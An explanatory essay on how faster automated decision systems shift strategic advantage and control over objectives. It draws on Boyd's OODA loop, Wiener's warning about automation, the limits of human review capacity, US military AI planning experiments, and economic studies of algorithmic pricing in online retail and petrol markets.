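# How faster automated decisions affect strategic advantage and control over objectives

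## What is a decision cycle, and who sets its objectives and limits?

Automated decision systems are programs and machines that take in information, choose an action and carry it out without waiting for a person. They set prices in online shops, trade shares, steer cars and aim air defences at incoming missiles. Many act faster than anyone can follow, so people have to control them mostly in advance, by setting their objectives and limits. Whoever sets these may hold the power, but speed could also favour whoever owns the fast machines, or leave nobody in charge.

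The standard way of breaking a decision into steps comes from John Boyd, a US Air Force fighter pilot who became a military theorist. His four steps are observe (receive information), orient (interpret it), decide (choose) and act (carry out the choice). A decision cycle is one full pass through these steps, up to the point of seeing the result. Most people know it as the OODA loop, but Boyd was still describing the steps as a straight line in 1989, more than a decade after he began using the term, according to Slightly East of New's *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*. Boyd also had a theory of tempo, about what a side gains by cycling faster than its opponent, but the definition of the cycle doesn't depend on it. Automation matters mainly because it shortens latency, the delay between an event and the response to it.

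### Three roles

Somebody has to supply the cycle's objective, which is what the system should achieve or maximise, because the four steps don't determine one. They usually also supply limits, which are constraints set in advance on what the system may do, such as a spending cap, a forbidden action or a required approval. The objective-setter is the person or body able to write or change the objective or limits. This role is easily confused with carrying out the decisions or owning the system that carries them out.

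*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) describes a lender that uses an AI agent, a program that pursues a goal over many steps, to manage loan accounts. The agent reads repayment histories, drafts reminders, and proposes restructuring some loans and freezing some accounts. If a manager tells it to reduce arrears and forbids it to freeze an account without approval, the manager is the objective-setter, and the agent and the clerk who approves its proposals carry out the decisions. The model may belong to a third party, such as an AI company that rents it to the lender. Darapaneni and colleagues divide responsibility similarly. In their scheme, the model's owner shares the blame for a bad prediction, the principal who set the objective shares the blame for a badly grounded recommendation, and the lender is responsible for what finally happens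 to the account.

The EU AI Act divides the roles differently. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market, while a deployer uses it under its own authority. Either can set objectives, since the provider may build in defaults that the deployer can't change, and the deployer may add its own instructions. The European Union's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) points to an imbalance of power between the people whom automated decisions affect and those who "design, deploy, or control" the systems. That warning is fair, but it groups designers, deployers and controllers together, and it is harder to say how power is divided among them.

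### In, on and before the loop

Writers on automation often describe the human as "in" or "on" the loop, a metaphor from control engineering, where a loop runs from sensor to controller to actuator and back. *Humanwashing* (2026) objects, with some justification, that these prepositions do little to convey who controls what. It is more useful to ask what happens if the person does nothing. Baum and Laux (2026) base their definitions in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* on roughly that test, and one of their examples, a partly self-driving car, covers every case.

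Suppose the car needs the driver's confirmation before it changes lanes. The driver is then a human in the loop, someone who must approve each action before it happens. The same car picks its own route around traffic and takes it unless the driver overrules it. For routes, the driver is a human on the loop, someone who watches and can intervene. Then a child runs into the road, and the car brakes by itself, too quickly for any driver to approve or veto it. But the driver may have been able to adjust the braking system's sensitivity or trigger distance weeks earlier, perhaps within a range set by law. That makes the driver a human before the loop, someone who sets in advance the conditions under which the system acts by itself.

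*Classifying human-AI agent interaction*, a guide from the software company Red Hat, uses the phrase "human before the loop", while Baum and Laux call much the same position "anticipatory". Baum and Laux also require that the person be able to review how the system behaved and change the setting. If nobody can revisit a choice while the system is in use, that choice is just part of the design. So a driver whose brakes have no adjustable setting isn't before the loop, though a manufacturer that can still update the software may be.

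Higher speed affects the driver's influence differently in each position. A driver in the loop keeps full influence at any speed, but only because the car waits for the driver, which cancels the benefit of acting faster. A driver on the loop is still allowed to take the wheel, but can no longer influence what happens once the car acts faster than the driver can react, even if nobody has changed the rules. Only settings made in advance keep working at full speed, but the driver has to choose them without seeing the child.

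The same problem occurs in office work. In *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026) imagine an AI secretary that handles dozens of emails an hour for the head of a research group. If she approves every reply, she is again making each decision herself, which defeats the purpose of delegating. If she only reviews the general pattern occasionally, she may learn of a breached confidence long after the email was sent. They propose that she write down rules and values beforehand, including the conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. The positions can therefore be combined, since a rule written before the loop can set when a person re-enters it.

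White (2026) similarly argues in *UNTYING THE OODA LOOP* that military commanders should set confidence thresholds and circuit breakers before the fight begins, because AI is collapsing Boyd's four steps into two, predict and act. A circuit breaker is a rule that automatically halts activity when some measure crosses a threshold. Whether such advance limits hold up in practice is a separate question.

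### Wiener's argument

The case for getting the instructions right at the start is much older than today's AI. Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in living things and machines), made it in *Science* in May 1960. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) starts from the premise that machines act far faster and more precisely than people over a limited range of tasks, and needn't be cleverer than people to do so.

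People may therefore understand how a machine performed a task only long after it has finished. They can still criticise the machine, but their criticism may come too late to matter. Wiener compares this to driving a car that may hit a wall before the driver has recognised the danger and tried to stop.

Wiener argues that because people act on feedback, an off switch is of little use to someone who lacks the information to know when to use it. He compares this to ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles work but the patient can't stand, because the body gives no reliable sense of its own position. He concludes that if a machine's action is so fast and so hard to reverse that people cannot usefully interfere once it has begun, they had better be sure that they have given it "the purpose which we really desire and not merely a colorful imitation".

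Wiener's best example is a bottle factory whose owner programs it for maximum productivity. The stock of unsaleable bottles bankrupts him before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The factory is not especially fast, but it makes bottles faster than the owner learns that they can't be sold. Wiener's general point is that difficulties arise whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is faster.

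The factory also shows that a limit can be simple. A rule that stopped the line once the warehouse held, say, two months' sales would have saved the business. The owner could have set that rule without fully describing what he wanted, but he would have had to think of it first.

Wiener's argument is conditional. Where people can easily undo an action or quickly see its effects, late criticism is still useful and a badly chosen objective does less harm.

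Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, replied in *Science* that September. He insisted that a machine is not a genie. Its apparent intentions, he wrote, are "the intentions of the human programmer, as specified in advance", or follow from those by rules the programmer supplied (reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*). Wiener had already rejected this view, noting that checkers programs that learn could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training and play, sometimes with tactics nobody had foreseen.

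On this question, the two men disagree less than they seem to, since both place the human contribution largely before the machine runs. They differ over how much of the result the programmer has really chosen, which matters a good deal to anyone who hopes to gain power by writing instructions.

### The arithmetic of review

Wiener's driver fails because a single event happens too quickly. People can also lose control when each decision is slow enough to check but there are too many to check them all.

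If a system makes 600 decisions an hour and a careful check takes two minutes, one reviewer can check 30 an hour, or 5%, and checking everything would take 20 people. If the system becomes ten times faster, checking everything would take 200 people, and one reviewer could check only 0.5%. Careful review is hard even at the lender's modest volume. In the example from Darapaneni and colleagues, a human reviews about 300 proposals a day, which would take ten hours at two minutes each.

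*Flow-by-Flow* (Naito, 2026) gives the condition for real review as V × L ≤ C, where V is the number of items in a period, L is the reviewer time each item needs, and C is the reviewer time available. The share of items that reviewers can cover is C/(V × L). In the first example, one person has 60 minutes to review 600 items that need 2 minutes each, so they can cover 60/1,200, or 5%.

Naito assumes that the workload V × L grows at a compound rate while capacity grows by a fixed amount each year, and proves that the workload must eventually exceed capacity. If the workload grows 30% a year and capacity is otherwise flat, doubling the staff delays that point by only 2.6 years, and permanently cutting the workload by 95% delays it by 11.4 years. Naito presents the constraint as an uncalibrated hypothesis, and the 30% is only an illustration, but continued compound growth would eventually overtake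 a one-off improvement of any size.

Reviewers under this sort of pressure usually keep approving things. Naito cites evidence that patent examiners searched less and granted more after promotions cut the hours they had for each application, and that the patents they granted were less valid on average. *Queue & AI* (2026) models why a sensible reviewer might behave this way. Time spent on one draft lengthens the wait for the others, so the reviewer checks only drafts that look risky enough to justify the delay.

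Romanchuk and Bondar (2026) argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* that approval becomes a ritual once the ratio of decisions to reviewing capacity passes some threshold. The reviewer still signs, but nobody has both authority over the decision and an understanding of it. They derive this from assumptions, including that a person must approve every decision individually, and do not measure it.

Many organisations can drop that assumption. One option is to review a sample of decisions. If 1% of the 600 decisions are wrong, the system makes six errors an hour, and a reviewer who checks a random 5% will find roughly one every three hours. Sampling therefore can't be relied on to stop particular errors, but over a few weeks it gives a decent estimate of the error rate and perhaps a reason to change the system's instructions.

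Another option is to send people only the decisions that matter most. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026) found that 36% of the agent workflows in a public collection included human approval, concentrated where actions were destructive, financial, external or in live systems. If only 30 of the 600 hourly decisions meet such criteria, one reviewer is enough, but someone has to write the criteria down beforehand. Sampling and selective approval both make review manageable by moving human influence from individual decisions to the instructions.

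*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) concludes that people can stay in control of automated research without following every result. The conditions include trustworthy machine checks, experts who audit a sample, and people who set each run's goals and can stop it.

### Three claims and a rival view

This reasoning lies behind three claims about speed and power:

1. The faster automated decisions become, the larger the share of outcomes that advance instructions fix.
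2. Power therefore moves to whoever writes those instructions.
3. That power brings a lasting advantage over rivals.

Wiener's argument and the arithmetic of review directly support only the claim about outcomes. Even for outcomes, a system may not follow the instructions it is given. The software developers in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) all saw a need to constrain their coding agents before assigning a task, but developers still felt they had little control over how the agents worked.

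Affecting outcomes by setting objectives gives a person or firm power only if they have a real choice about which objectives to set. A firm that must copy its competitors' instructions to survive may not have that choice. For a firm to have a lasting advantage, its rivals must also be unable to copy its instructions or match the speed of its decisions.

On the rival view, people do lose control over individual decisions, but that control does not pass to whoever writes the instructions. It may pass to the owners of the machinery, because instructions are often cheap to copy, while fast networks, chips and missile batteries are expensive, and their owners can decide whose instructions to run. Or nobody may have control, because the instructions are too vague, automated systems on opposing sides react to one another, and human approval has become the ritual that Romanchuk and Bondar describe.

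To tell these possibilities apart, we need cases where different people set the objectives, carry out the decisions and own the machines. A trading firm that does all three may well grow rich from speed, but we can't tell from its profits alone whether they came from the instructions or the hardware.

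## When does deciding faster than a rival bring an advantage?

The best-known argument that deciding faster than a rival brings an advantage is Boyd's theory of tempo, which he built on his four steps.

### Boyd's theory of tempo

In *Patterns of Conflict*, a set of briefing slides in Air University's *A Discourse on Winning and Losing*, Boyd called for a fighter aircraft that could gain and lose energy faster than its opponent and also out-turn it, so that its pilot could choose when to fight. He then extended the idea to conflict in general, arguing that to win, a side should work at a faster tempo than its adversary or, better still, get inside the adversary's decision cycle.

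Suppose one commander completes a decision cycle in 20 minutes and her opponent needs 60. By the time he acts on what he saw at noon, it is one o'clock and she has moved three times. His order may have suited the situation at noon, but that situation no longer exists. Boyd thought the slower side would struggle to form any picture that matched events, overreact to some things, underreact to others and eventually collapse into confusion.

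Only relative speed matters here, so Boyd wanted to speed up his own side and also slow the enemy down, for example by distorting what the enemy could observe. Grant Hammond, who wrote the introduction to the Air University edition, explains that Boyd's "rapidity" also included knowing when to slow down.

Popular versions of Boyd's theory tend to emphasize speed and leave out orientation, the way people interpret the world. Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the cycle because it shapes what people notice, choose and do. In *Organic Design for Command and Control* (2026), a new edition of a briefing from the 1980s, he calls it the *Schwerpunkt*, a German military term for the main point of effort. He also warns that rapid and varied action without harmony and initiative leads to confusion and eventually chaos on one's own side.

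Boyd doubted that armed forces could buy a better command system. The US military had responded to failures such as Desert One, the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, with more sensors, computers and satellites. Boyd wanted commanders and subordinates to share enough experience to act together with few explicit messages, which would also save time.

The air war over Vietnam gives some support to his emphasis. Raska (2025), in *Mitigating the Risks of AI-Driven OODA Loops in Military Decision-Making*, notes that the American Sparrow missile succeeded less than 12% of the time, so a pilot who fired first would still usually miss. The US Navy then greatly improved its results with Top Gun, a realistic combat training programme it began in 1969.

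Still, Boyd's theory is a useful way of thinking that lacks strong empirical support. Johnson (2022), who is sympathetic to Boyd, acknowledges this in *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, and also that critics see little use for the theory in civil wars or nuclear crises.

### "Speed wins"

Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, made a much simpler claim in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the renamed Department of Defense. On 9 January 2026, he wrote that military AI would be a race for the foreseeable future, "and therefore speed wins". He told the department to treat cycle time and adoption rates as decisive variables, and to treat moving too slowly as a greater risk than "imperfect alignment" (alignment is how well a system does what people intend).

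Hegseth conflates how quickly the armed forces adopt new technology with how quickly a unit completes a decision cycle. On adoption, he wants the latest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. But getting a new model five months before a rival is a different advantage from answering an attack five minutes sooner, and evidence for one isn't evidence for the other. He also assumes much of the answer in his "therefore" by treating war as a race, which the fastest side wins by definition. It is debatable how far war is a race.

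In *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, Annett (2026) expects better and faster decision-making to prove decisive, because a side that commits quickly can narrow its opponent's options. But she also wants armed forces to measure the quality of decisions.

Johnson objects that automation speeds up most of the cycle without supplying judgement about new situations. He accepts that it helps when the information is good and the judgements are precise and fairly predictable, as in satellite navigation or logistics. But machine learning finds patterns in past data, and there is little such data for some of the gravest decisions, such as those in a nuclear war. Enemies also plant false information and change how they fight. In these cases a commander still has to work out what is going on, and a faster system may only produce a wrong assessment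 sooner.

Johnson was writing about the narrow, single-task systems of 2022. Far more general systems exist now, so his claim that machines can't cope with novelty looks weaker. His point about scarce data and deception has held up better, because a more capable system can still be wrong if an enemy controls the data it receives.

### Four conditions

In Boyd's dogfight, the first pilot to land a shot wins because the other pilot has lost his plane and can't shoot back. Many contests don't work this way. For example, a general who holds back reserves until the enemy's main attack is clear benefits from deliberately moving second.

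The opponent in a dogfight also has nowhere to shelter. An air force that has dispersed its planes and hardened its bases can absorb a first strike and answer later, so the attacker gains less by acting quickly. But an attacker can sometimes bypass shelter. In the German campaign of 1940, one of Boyd's examples of superior tempo, the attackers largely went around France's Maginot Line.

Third, the information has to be good enough. A fighter pilot can often see the opponent, while a general may have to guess where a whole army is.

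A rough calculation shows how these three conditions interact. Suppose a prize worth 100 goes to whichever side acts first, if that side has read the situation correctly. A side that takes its time has a 50% chance of being first and, independently, a 90% chance of being right, so its expected gain is 0.5 × 0.9 × 100 = 45. If it hurries, it has a 90% chance of being first but only a 60% chance of being right, so its expected gain is 54. Hurrying is therefore the better choice as long as a mistake carries no penalty beyond missing the prize.

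If each mistake causes a loss of 50, hurrying is worth 54 − 0.4 × 50 = 34, while taking time is worth 45 − 0.1 × 50 = 40. With these invented numbers, hurrying is better only if the loss from each mistake is below 30, or below 15 if the rival can protect half the prize.

Hegseth's judgement that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment depends on these quantities, so it could easily hold for sorting supply requests but not for launching missiles.

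Daniels (2021), in *Speeding Up the OODA Loop with AI*, adds that the best moment to act isn't always the earliest. A side can go through its cycle so quickly that it loses track of what its adversary is doing. He also doubts that the model extends from two pilots to a whole military, where many units work at different speeds and depend on one another.

The last condition is that deciding must be the slow step.

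### The slowest step

Suppose a cycle takes 60 minutes and deciding takes 10 of them. The other 50 are spent gathering information, passing on orders and moving people and equipment. If a machine makes deciding 100 times faster, that step takes 0.1 minutes and the whole cycle takes 50.1. The cycle is then about 1.2 times as fast, and even an instant decision would hardly improve on that. Halving the other 50 minutes instead, without any AI, would cut the cycle to 35 minutes, making it about 1.7 times as fast.

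Now suppose that deciding takes 50 of the 60 minutes. The same machine cuts the cycle to 10.5 minutes, making it 5.7 times as fast. If a person then spends five minutes checking the machine's choice, the cycle is only 3.9 times as fast as the original.

Amdahl's law, from computer science, describes how much speeding up one step speeds up a whole cycle. If a step takes up a share *f* of the cycle's time and becomes *s* times faster, the whole cycle becomes 1/((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*) times faster. However large *s* is, the whole cycle can't become more than 1/(1 − *f*) times faster.

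A gain of 1.2 may still be worth having. If the rival's cycle takes 55 minutes, a side that cuts its own from 60 minutes to 50.1 goes from always finishing second to always finishing first. Where the first mover takes everything, as in some automated trading, that can be worth as much as a gain of 5.7. But the rival can retake the lead by cutting five minutes from its own cycle. Boyd's kind of confusion also depends on making several moves for each one the opponent makes, which a gain of 1.2 doesn't allow.

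Large organisations often have the first sort of cycle, in which steps other than the decision itself take a lot of time. Johnson quotes a similar observation from Boyd, that cycles lengthen at higher levels of command and the faster rhythm of lower levels has to fit within the slower rhythm above them.

### What exercises with AI have measured

In the US Air Force's Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments, software teams build AI tools in about two weeks, and battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, try them in simulated combat. In the first experiment, in 2025, the tools made decisions seven times faster and tripled the number of valid solutions, according to Air Force figures reported by Breaking Defense.

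In the second experiment, human staff drew up three plans of attack in about 16 minutes, while AI tools drew up ten in roughly eight seconds, or about 400 times faster per plan. But some of the machine plans wouldn't have worked, as Major General Robert Claude admitted in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). The errors were subtle, such as failing to pick the right sensor for the weather, so it would take some expertise to catch them.

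The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* gives a more favorable account, reporting that the tools were as accurate as people. One tool's recommendations were valid 70% of the time, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. Two companies each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. That is too many to use, since a reviewer spending a minute on each would need more than 100 hours to read one company's solutions.

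The third experiment, in autumn 2025, is the best evidence so far that faster decisions need not be less accurate. *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026) describes seven teams whose tools worked with American, Canadian and British operators. The AI systems produced plans in under a minute, and 97% of the best tool's plans were viable. People typically took around 19 minutes, and only 48% of their plans were viable. That human score matters for Johnson's argument because it is easy to compare machines with an ideal commander instead of with real people.

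However, 97% was the best tool's score, not the average. The simulation also couldn't fully represent weather, so organisers introduced its effects by hand, for example by closing an airfield. Since weather was Claude's example of what the earlier tools got wrong, the high score doesn't show that developers have fixed that problem.

These experiments mostly timed one step. In May 2026 the Air Force linked three steps, using tools that identified possible targets and threats, matched forces to them and then generated plans. Captain Adam Sochia, an air battle manager, said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking and could now complete five or six in that time, as DefenseScoop reported in *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* (2026).

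That is a large gain, though far less than 400 times. It is also one participant's estimate for a different task, and the Air Force was still analysing its data. Still, it is roughly what we would expect from Amdahl's law. If the team handled taskings one at a time, each still took around ten minutes. If the tools needed only seconds, as in the earlier tests, nearly all of that time went on something other than computing.

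Army planning takes longer and involves more people. The Army hopes that COA-GPT, an experimental planning tool, will cut planning from days or hours to seconds, according to the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026). A brigade of the 101st Airborne Division that used AI tools at a training centre took about 23 hours to produce each of three complete operations orders. Three of its staff officers, writing for the Modern War Institute, consider this much faster than most brigades manage under such pressure, but they had no comparison group. The Army reserves two-thirds of planning time for subordinate units, so when an order takes 23 hours to produce, the whole planning process takes nearly three days.

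Staff may spend some of the time they save in writing on reading longer documents. Small Wars Journal (2026) described a staff exercise in which summaries that had rarely exceeded three pages grew to an average of 20. The longer summaries covered more, including guidance on reallocating air support, but at two minutes a page, each reader would need 40 minutes instead of six.

Badly framed prompts can also waste time. In a staff college war game, officers first gave an AI system a prompt that detailed every friendly action. The results consistently favoured the friendly side, and people had to keep correcting them. A simpler prompt that gave only the main effort and key tasks produced far more realistic results, according to a separate article in Small Wars Journal (2026). Students at the Marine Command and Staff College tried language models in four planning exercises. Afterwards, a faculty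 member and a graduate argued in War on the Rocks that planning teams should reorganise their work around AI, with checkpoints built in.

In *AI Command and Staff*, Wilcox and Metcalf (2026) describe two exercises at the US Army War College in July 2025 that went less well. Both used Donovan, a Scale AI system that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. In a war game about the Pacific, one team asked Donovan for a plan as soon as the organisers allowed it. The plan looked sound but ignored limits on resources, and the players realised this only 30 minutes into the game. Even then, one of them objected that "the machine said it was okay". This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, and the team nearly lost the game because of it.

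In the other exercise, students worked out a US response to a Chinese cyber-attack and settled on a far less aggressive policy than Donovan had first recommended. Neither they nor Donovan brought up Taiwan, which the lead facilitator thought they should have considered. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't reason about something for which it has no precedent. This case doesn't support so strong a conclusion, because the students missed Taiwan too and GPT-4o was already more than a year old. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal and don't measure how much time the system saved.

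The Air Force has begun to give operators problems closer to the ones that worry Johnson. In its latest DASH experiment, described in Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, the organisers drew on game theory and changed the rules of engagement during the simulation. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, wants operators to face ambiguous problems with no perfect answer, and says that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". Henley gives no speed or error figures for this experiment, so it is unclear whether the large gains on well-defined planning problems carry over to ambiguous ones.

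## How can a fast automated rule let one firm dictate terms to a slower one?

Boyd wanted the faster side to act so quickly that its opponent lost track of events, but in price competition, a fast firm may do better if its slower rival knows exactly what will happen. Brown and MacKay (2025), in *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing*, show how this works in a model of two competing firms. Without any agreement between them, the firm with a fast pricing program can push the other into charging far more than it would under ordinary competition. The fast firm keeps nearly all of the extra profit.

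### A rule with a target and a punishment

The slow firm in the model can change its price only at the start of each period, say once an hour. It tries to earn as much as it can in that period and ignores later ones. This rules out ordinary collusion, in which firms keep prices high because each fears losing future profits if it cheats.

Both firms set prices at the same time, but the fast firm's program can then see the rival's price and respond before the period ends. The fast firm's speed advantage, α, is the share of the period that remains when its program responds. If the rival must keep its price for an hour and the program responds after 15 minutes, α is 3/4. α ranges from 0, where the firms only set prices simultaneously, to 1, where the program responds instantly.

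The fast firm is also committed to its rule for some time, so others can count on it to follow the rule. At the start of each period, there is a probability γ that the firm can't rewrite its rule. If γ is 0.9, a rule lasts ten periods on average. The firm also weights next period's profit by β relative to this period's. Being bound in the future matters only as far as the firm cares about the future, so Brown and MacKay measure commitment by the product βγ, which ranges from 0 to almost 1.

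The fast firm's program follows a rule that contains a target price for each firm. The program starts at its own target price and stays there as long as the rival charges the rival's target price. If the rival charges anything else, the program punishes it by switching to whatever price is then most profitable for the fast firm, which is usually much lower.

The rival will go along with this only if no other price would earn it more. Call the target prices *a* for the fast firm and *b* for the rival, and let π(own price, other firm's price) be the rival's profit. If the rival tries some other price *x*, the program responds with R(*x*). The rival stays in line if, for every *x*,

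π(*b*, *a*) ≥ (1 − α) × π(*x*, *a*) + α × π(*x*, R(*x*)).

The right-hand side has two parts because the rival gains from undercutting until the program responds, then suffers the punishment for the rest of the period. The fast firm picks the most profitable pair of target prices that meets this condition.

### A worked example

Suppose production costs nothing and each firm sells 1 − (3/4)*p* + (1/2)*q* units, where *p* is its own price and *q* is its rival's. If a firm raises its price by 0.10, it loses 0.075 units of sales and its rival gains 0.05 units.

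The table shows what happens when the fast firm has neither feature, one of them at full strength, or both, with collusion for comparison.

| What the fast firm has | Fast firm's price | Rival's price | Fast firm's profit | Rival's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Commitment only | 1.14 | 1.05 | 0.76 | 0.82 |
| Speed only | 1.05 | 1.14 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Both | 1.93 | 2.15 | 1.21 | 0.76 |
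| (Collusion) | 2.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With commitment only, the firm fixes its price at 1.14. The rival can safely raise its own price a little while still undercutting the firm, so the rival gets most of the benefit. With speed only, the positions are reversed. The rival knows that the firm's program will respond to any price cut, so it has less reason to cut. It settles on 1.14, and the program undercuts it at 1.05.

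With both features, the program charges 1.93 as long as the rival charges 2.15. If the rival charges some other price *x*, the program charges (2 + *x*)/3. If the fast firm stayed at 1.93, the rival would do best to undercut it at 1.31, earning 1.29. But the program would instantly drop to 1.10, leaving the rival with 0.75. The rival's best price other than 2.15 is 1.14, which earns it 0.76, exactly what it earns by charging 2.15.

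A slower program would have to offer the rival better terms. If α were 3/4, a rival that cut its price to 1.31 would earn at a rate of 1.29 for a quarter of the period and 0.75 for the rest. That averages about 0.88, so the rival would no longer accept 0.76.

### Why the two features need each other

The rival can easily believe the program's threat, because punishment is the fast firm's most profitable response. The rival has less reason to trust the fast firm to leave it alone if it obeys. Once the rival is charging 2.15, the fast firm could cut its own price to 1.38 and earn more than 1.4 instead of 1.21. A rival that expected this would never charge 2.15. Commitment solves the problem by preventing the fast firm from making that cut.

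The fast firm needs both speed, to punish a price cut, and commitment, to stop itself from exploiting a rival that obeys. In the example, commitment alone adds about 0.01 to its profit and speed alone adds about 0.07, but together they add 0.46.

In this case, a firm gains almost nothing from a lasting rule alone and fairly little from speed alone, which matters for whether power goes to the people who write instructions or the people who own fast machinery. The result also raises doubts about the idea that people who set objectives get their power from being able to change the instructions, because this firm gains by giving up some of that ability.

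Brown and MacKay argue that pricing software can bind a firm, even though the firm can usually edit its own code, because firms rewrite their pricing rules much less often than the rules change prices. Vendors advertise that customers can "set it and forget it", and one source Brown and MacKay cite praises pricing software for preventing rash decisions. Leaving the rules alone is more a habit than a guarantee, and a manager who noticed an easy profit might change them.

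But the fast firm doesn't need both features at full strength. With full commitment, it earns more than its share of collusive profits once α passes roughly 0.5. At about 0.8, the rival's price also rises above the collusive level.

### Who pays

"Coercion" is a slightly odd word for what happens to the rival, because it earns slightly more than it would if neither firm had an algorithm (0.76 instead of 0.75). It sells less than half as much as before, but at more than twice the price. The firm with the algorithm can't push the rival's earnings much lower, because the rival can always charge 1.14 and accept the punishment.

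Customers are worse off. Their benefit, called consumer surplus, is the difference between what goods are worth to them and what they pay. For the demand in this example, it is 2.25 under ordinary competition, 1.00 under collusion and about 0.97 when the fast firm has both features. Compared with ordinary competition, customers lose about 1.28 and the two firms together gain 0.47. The difference is lost because people buy less.

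One firm acting alone can hurt customers more than a cartel would. A cartel cares about both firms' profits, so it sets both prices at 2.00. The fast firm cares only about its own profit, so it pushes the rival's price above 2.00 to draw customers away from it.

### A rival that doesn't know the rule

So far we have assumed that the rival understands the rule perfectly, which few real firms would. Brown and MacKay also consider a rival that sees only its own prices and profits. It changes its price a little, checks whether profit went up, and keeps moving in whichever direction raises profit. If both firms learned this way and set their prices at the same time, they would end up at the competitive price of 1.00.

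Against this rival, the fast firm can use a simpler rule and always charge a fixed fraction of the rival's price. If it responds instantly, the best fraction in the example is 12/13, or about 92%. Because the fast firm's price moves with the rival's, the rival wins few customers by cutting its price and loses few by raising it. In the rival's own data, customers therefore appear to barely care about price, and it gradually raises its price to 1.73. The fast firm charges 1.60 and earns about 1.07, still more than under collusion, while the rival earns about 0.87.

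In one simulation with α at 0.7, this took around 20 periods, which is about three weeks if the rival changes its price daily or nearly five months if it does so weekly. This works even if the rival doesn't know it has a competitor, but the fast firm needs to know a good deal about demand to choose the right fraction.

### Evidence from online shops and petrol stations

Petrol station managers often used to check competitors' prices once a day, on the way to work. Software has sped this up more for some sellers than for others, so researchers can compare fast sellers with slow ones. None of the main studies observes the rules inside a firm's software, so they test only parts of the model.

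For *Competition in Pricing Algorithms* (2023), Brown and MacKay collected hourly prices for seven brands of allergy drugs at Amazon, Walmart, Target, CVS and Walgreens between April 2018 and October 2019. They don't identify individual retailers in their results. Two of the five could change prices within an hour, one changed them daily, and two changed them weekly, just after midnight on Sunday.

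The fast retailers did watch the slow ones. When one of the weekly retailers changed a product's price, the two fastest made 13% and 34% more changes than usual to their own prices for that product over the next three days. Brown and MacKay compared these weeks with weeks in which the slow retailer left its price alone, which makes coincidence less likely. Because the slow retailer's price stands for a week, a response that takes two or three days gives an α of about 0.6 or 0.7.

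Identical products cost about 10% more at the daily retailer than at the fastest one, and about 30% more at the weekly retailers. This matches the "speed only" row of the table, where the slower firm charges more. But the weekly retailers may have charged more for other reasons, such as loyal customers or higher costs. Brown and MacKay estimate that the differences in technology raised average prices by 5% and profits by 10% compared with a simulated market where firms set prices simultaneously. These estimates depend on the accuracy of their model.

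The best evidence that unequal speed itself raises prices comes from Melbourne, where a legal settlement suddenly slowed one petrol retailer. Byrne, de Roos and colleagues studied the case in *Asymmetric Information Sharing in Oligopoly* (2025). The city's five big retailers had been sharing prices every 15 or 30 minutes through a platform, Informed Sources. Australia's competition regulator alleged that this helped them coordinate, and in December 2015 one of the five, Coles, agreed to leave the platform in April 2016. Coles had to stay off it for five years, according to the University of Liverpool's *The unwelcome effects of limiting price information sharing among oligopoly rivals* (2026).

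The regulator expected more competition, but Informed Sources began sending people to record prices at about three-quarters of Coles's stations each day. This let the other four retailers keep tracking Coles's prices, although Coles could no longer keep up with theirs.

Byrne and colleagues compared daily prices at individual stations before and after the change. Margins over the wholesale price rose by 5.9 cents a litre at Coles and 3.4 cents at its rivals, an increase of roughly 50%. Coles lost a third of its market share, while its rivals' shares grew by an average of 45%. Coles's daily profit rose by 4%, while its rivals' rose by 38% to 77%. The total increase in profit across the market was an estimated 33 million Australian dollars a year. The researchers observed prices directly but relied partly on a model of where drivers buy petrol to estimate profits.

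Byrne and colleagues argue that ignorance gave Coles commitment. Because Coles couldn't react quickly, its rivals could count on its price staying where it was, and they had less reason to undercut it aggressively. The researchers credit the economist Thomas Schelling's 1960 work with the idea that a side can gain by limiting itself. But Coles gained very little from its commitment, and the firms that could still react gained a lot. In the researchers' simple two-firm model, the firm that stays informed gains 4.5 times as much as the one that doesn't. Each retailer would therefore rather that another one left the platform, which may explain why none had left voluntarily.

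Melbourne supports the "speed only" row because its slow firm charges more and its fast firm earns more. It doesn't show that a fast firm can use a lasting rule to raise prices to the collusive level.

Evidence from Germany counts against a strong version of that claim. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied petrol stations there after pricing software became widely available in 2017. They couldn't see which stations had bought it, so they inferred adoption from abrupt changes in at least two of four behaviours within four weeks, such as changing prices more often and responding faster to competitors. About 20% of stations met this test. Because adopters may differ from other stations, the researchers estimated the software's effect using how widely each station's brand had adopted it.

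Two of the researchers, Clark and Ershov (2023), report in a separate article, *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, that adoption raised margins by about 15%. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose by almost 40% when every station adopted. An earlier working paper by Assad and the same co-authors put the overall rise at 9% and the rise in two-station markets at 28%, so the exact sizes are uncertain.

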